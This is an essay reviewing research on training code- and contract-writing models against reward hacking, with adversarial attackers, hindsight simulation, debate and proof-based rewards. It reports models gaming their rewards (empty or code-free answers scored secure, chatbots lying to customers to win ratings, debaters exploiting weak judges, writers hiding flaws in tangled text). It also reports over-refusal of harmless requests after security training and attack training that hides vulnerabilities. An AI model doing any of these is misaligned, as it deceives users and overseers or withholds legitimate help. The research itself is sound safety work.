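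*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) applies this approach to code. Its system, SecCoderX, uses a learned vulnerability detector to supply the reward. An empty program would always count as safe, so the researchers also reward the model for keeping the length and structure of its code close to what it wrote before training. Code that the detector rates secure but is too short to be useful gets a negative score. These rules keep the model from earning reward with empty programs, but they also discourage complete redesigns, which some insecure programs need.

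For contracts, the predictor might be a panel of models that rule on invented disputes. Such models can change their answers when someone rephrases a question, and training would push the drafting model towards whatever wording sways them. A developer can make the panel harder to exploit by taking the lowest score from several different predictors, adding each trick it discovers to their training data, and paying lawyers to check a random sample of the highest-scoring drafts. The sample has to include drafts that nobody suspects, because those would contain any undetected tricks.

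### Simulating consequences before the rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate how advice will turn out and show evaluators the result before asking for a rating, so that evaluators don't have to predict it themselves. They call this *hindsight simulation*.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it. Let *U(a, s)* be the value of choosing *a* when the facts are *s*. There are then two ways to estimate how good the advice was:

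- foresight value = E[*U(a, s)*], with *s* drawn from what the shopper believes after the conversation;
- hindsight value = E[*U(a, s)*], with *s* drawn from a simulator that has not seen the conversation.

If a suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the shopper is 95% sure of the chatbot's claim, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. A simulator with the true product details gives −1 because the television is unsuitable. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying, but not the simulator's value, because the simulator never receives its claims. Even a somewhat inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no reason to lie.

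The experiments used small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training examples for each kind of advice. When the rating came straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the advice got worse. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two of the trained chatbots:

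| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, which scored 0. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this. The benefit also extended somewhat beyond shopping. A model trained only on shopping advice scored 0.50 on a test of avoiding invented facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

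These results are strong evidence against immediate ratings, but shopping is easy to simulate because a table of product features settles whether the customer got what they needed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. For contracts, a simulator can generate a flood or a ransomware attack without seeing the draft, which keeps the event independent of the draft, as the method requires. But the simulator has to read the draft to generate the opponent's best argument, and a simulated judge has to read it to rule on that argument. Once they read it, the writer can influence the simulation again. The experiments had no opponents, so they do not test how well the method works against one.

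### A writer against an attacker

A developer can add an opponent by training two models together. The writer *W* produces a draft *y*, and the attacker *A* reads it and chooses an attack *x*. An adjudicator decides how large a loss *L(y, x)* the attack causes. If *B(y)* is the draft's value before anyone attacks it, the training objective is

max over *W* of min over *A* of E[*B(y)* − *L(y, x)*],

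where the average is over drafting tasks. The writer wants the final value to be as high as possible, and the attacker wants it to be as low as possible.

Suppose the writer can produce three drafts of a contract, and an attacker knows two attacks, one on a deadline and one on a definition. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Draft | Value before attack | Loss from deadline attack | Loss from definition attack | Worst final value |
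|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0 | 120 | −20 |
| Balanced | 50 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Overlong | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

If the two attacks were equally likely, the short draft would have the best average, 40. The max-min objective selects the balanced draft, because it leaves the client with at least 30 under either attack. But if the attacker in training has found only the deadline attack, the short draft appears to leave the client with 100. The writer then learns to produce the short draft, because it learns to withstand only the attacks that its opponent can find. The first outsider who thinks of the definition attack leaves the client 120 worse off.

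In practice, developers alternate between training the writer and training the attacker. A writer trained against only the latest attacker may lose its ability to resist earlier ones, so developers often keep several attackers.

*Code-A1* (2026) is close to this scheme. One model writes programs and is rewarded when they pass tests, while another reads the programs and is rewarded for writing tests that expose defects. Each training problem comes with a correct solution, without which the tester could claim a defect by demanding a wrong answer. The tester must also write a fixed number of tests, so that it cannot gain by submitting only one or a great many. But these tests check for ordinary incorrect results, and an attacker who wants to steal data needs a different kind of search.

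Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, use real exploits, though their defender reviews code instead of writing it. The attacker edits a copy of a real web application to complete a programming task while hiding a known type of weakness. Its edit has to build, pass the tests, complete the task and let a prepared exploit succeed. The reward is

*F* × (1 − *q*),

where *F* is 1 if the edit meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the average confidence that four defenders place in the correct verdict. If they are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% confident that a dangerous edit is vulnerable, *q* is 0.5 and the attacker earns 0.5. An edit that merely looks dangerous earns nothing. The attacker also writes harmless edits, so the defenders can't succeed by flagging everything.

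The trained defender correctly classified 87.0% of edits to the application used in training, but only 64.8% on four other applications, where guessing would score 50%. A model given ordinary training on security examples scored 59.3%. The defender scored 60.8% if the attacker stopped improving during training, so most of its gain over ordinary training depended on the attacker continuing to adapt. On VulnGym, a benchmark built from published vulnerabilities, a larger defender found 23 of 172, up from 7 before training.

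These improvements are real but modest. The defender that classified edits would also raise too many false alarms in ordinary use. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if 5% of edits were vulnerable, only about 31% of its warnings would be right. The attacker learned new ways to hide weaknesses, but the weaknesses themselves came from a fixed list, so the defender had no practice with any others.

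A model can also serve as its own opponent. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model continue the same partly written program in secure and vulnerable ways, then trained it to tell the two apart at the point where they diverged. This helps with the credit problem by focusing training on the few lines that make the program secure or vulnerable. The pass rate of CodeLlama-7B, an old model, rose to 75.8% on Python security benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for training on good examples alone. But the method covers only mistakes the model itself can produce.

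### Debate and prover-verifier games

When a judge instead of a computer decides the outcome, an attacker can win by misleading the judge. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may be less capable than either, chooses between them. Training rewards the winner. Honest debaters should win more often if, as hoped, exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

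*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback and found less exploitation of the reward with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews other, earlier experiments in which debate training made judges more accurate and improved mathematical reasoning. However, the debaters in the mathematics experiment also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

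The finding in that paper's title is a warning for developers, because a training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Models would have to do most of the judging, and the weaker models did not correct their judgments as people did. The debate-training researchers also leave for future work any task whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as contract drafting.

*Prover-verifier games* train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a "helpful" prover tried to convince the checker of correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one tried to convince it of wrong solutions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this training also made solutions easier for people with little time to check. That addresses the problem Wen and colleagues found, in which a model rewarded only for correctness gave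 explanations that left evaluators unsure.

Making answers easier to check can reduce their accuracy, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer and accuracy did not fall, but the researchers had not yet tested them on people. Contract drafting could be split the same way, with one model writing the contract and another writing notes that show where it handles each of the client's requirements. A reviewer would still have to compare the notes with the clauses, since an opponent will attack only the clauses.

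### Tests and proofs as rewards

Developers have a more direct option for code, because a program can calculate the reward. But quick automated checks are easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combined a score for working code, weighted 0.6, with a score for security, weighted 0.4. The security score came from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program got a perfect security score and the model could not learn anything from that part of the reward.

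In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on examples of reasoning about specific security rules. They then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts, with rewards from Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru, functional tests and a model that checked whether responses helped with cyberattacks. The trained model learned to write no code, because a response without code always counted as secure. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for a refusal without code to 0.8 and reserved the full reward for secure code.

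The 14-billion-parameter version improved far more on one benchmark than on another. On CodeLMSec, where another static analyser judges the code, the share of code rated secure rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On CWEval, which also runs the code to test whether it works and is secure, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. The benchmarks contain different tasks, but a gap this large suggests that the model learned to avoid patterns that analysers flag more than it learned to write working, secure programs.

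Proofs are a better reward because a valid one covers every input within the specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models write programs together with their proofs. The verifier splits each specification into smaller statements, and the model gets partial credit for the weighted share it proves. A complete proof earns 2 extra points. A separate audit subtracts 1 point if the model changed the specification and 3 if it assumed something it was supposed to prove.

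| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest attempt with *Ω* = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Complete proof of a weakened specification | 0 at most |
| "Proof" that assumes what it should prove | −2 at most |
| No submission | −1.5 |

An honest failure scores higher than cheating. On new problems from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with formal specifications, the share that the largest model could write and prove rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that only distinguished success from failure, the share reached 71.0%, because when all of a model's attempts at a hard problem failed, they got the same score no matter how close they came.

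Ma and colleagues also tested whether this helped with real software. The agent had to fix a fault in a Python project and prove that a separate, simplified program behaved as the fix required. After training, 88.1% of attempts had a complete proof, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests, up from 59.6%. The gap between proofs and passing fixes remains partly because the proof covers the simplified program, which differs from the software that people run.

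### Attackers that training did not include

A model that resists the attacker it trained against may still fail against others, so the most useful tests use outside attackers. PurpCode faced five university teams in a competition run by Amazon. Its researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter version on 1,000 of the teams' conversations, all of which had targeted a smaller version. CodeGuru rated 77.6% of the larger version's responses secure, compared with 57.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

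The attacking teams were new, but their attacks were scored with CodeGuru, the same tool Liu and colleagues had used to reward the model. The teams therefore had an incentive to find responses that broke the same rules. The result is good evidence that PurpCode can pass CodeGuru's checks under attack, but it does not show how the code would fare against an attacker who exploits something CodeGuru can't detect.

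*Peer Pressure* gave its algorithm a fairer test on *jailbreaks*, requests worded to make a model give harmful help. It trained a guard model against an attacker that rewrote requests, then tested the guard on a separate collection of 1,725 prompts, with a judge that had not been used in training. Attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time without a guard, 8.9% with the existing guard WildGuard and 4.6% with the new one. But the collection was fixed, and a determined attacker would keep changing the prompts until one worked.

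Neither group of researchers gave a new attacker weeks to search a trained model's programs for vulnerabilities, as attackers can with a released program. The experiments with trained opponents cover only code, jailbreaks and questions with known answers, so there are no comparable results for contracts.

### Errors that reviewers share

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some errors will survive all these methods. They examine a plan to have AI systems do the research that shows whether the next, more capable AI is safe. Much of that research consists of judgements that have no clear test of success and on which people are often wrong in the same direction. If models are trained on reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers tend to miss, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

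The errors may also be correlated. Ten studies that all depend on one mistaken assumption are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. The problem is worse with models because copies share weights and training. The paper argues that debate and similar methods don't solve this, because they break a question into parts without a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

The strongest reply is that people have always worked with flawed judgement, and later experience corrects it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but they think AI safety is an exception because a mistaken assurance could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

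The reply works better for contracts and code, where people can usually survive a failure and learn from it. Its weakness is that one model can repeat a mistake many times before the first verdict. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 contracts, each with a 1% chance of failing in court. If the risks are independent, about 100 will fail, and the owners of the other contracts will be warned by the early failures. If all 10,000 depend on the same clause, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of failures is the same, but the owners may get no warning. Using several differently worded clauses would limit the damage but lose some of the convenience of a standard form.

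### Overlong and defensive drafts

Training against an attacker can also make a writer too cautious. In the three-draft example, a reward that counted only losses would select the overlong draft, because no attack lowers its value by more than 5. But that draft is worth only 20 before any attack, compared with 50 for the balanced one, because the other side will spend weeks negotiating it or refuse to sign. In code, the same kind of reward would produce programs full of unnecessary checks.

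Security training can make a model refuse harmless requests and program less well. In the *PurpCode* experiments, the older method SafeCoder raised a model's score on CodeLMSec from 39.6% to 97.9%, but the share of harmless security-related requests that the model answered fell from 90.1% to 26.3%, and its score on an ordinary programming test fell from 79.9% to 48.8%. PurpCode matched the gain on CodeLMSec but answered 97.9% of the harmless requests. Its training included ordinary programming tasks and basic security questions, and penalized the model for refusing the questions.

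A contract-writing model needs a similar penalty for length. The reward could subtract the estimated cost of negotiating each page. The attacker could earn points only for a reading that the adjudicator accepts and that would cost the client more than fixing the draft. Tests should include routine deals in which the best draft is short.

A writer might also win by producing sentences so tangled that the attacker overlooks a real gap, which a more patient opponent could find later. Obscurity is harder to measure than length, but developers can check for it by giving the same drafts to a stronger attacker than the one used in training. If the stronger attacker finds many more flaws in the tangled drafts than in the plain ones, the writer has learned to hide its mistakes.
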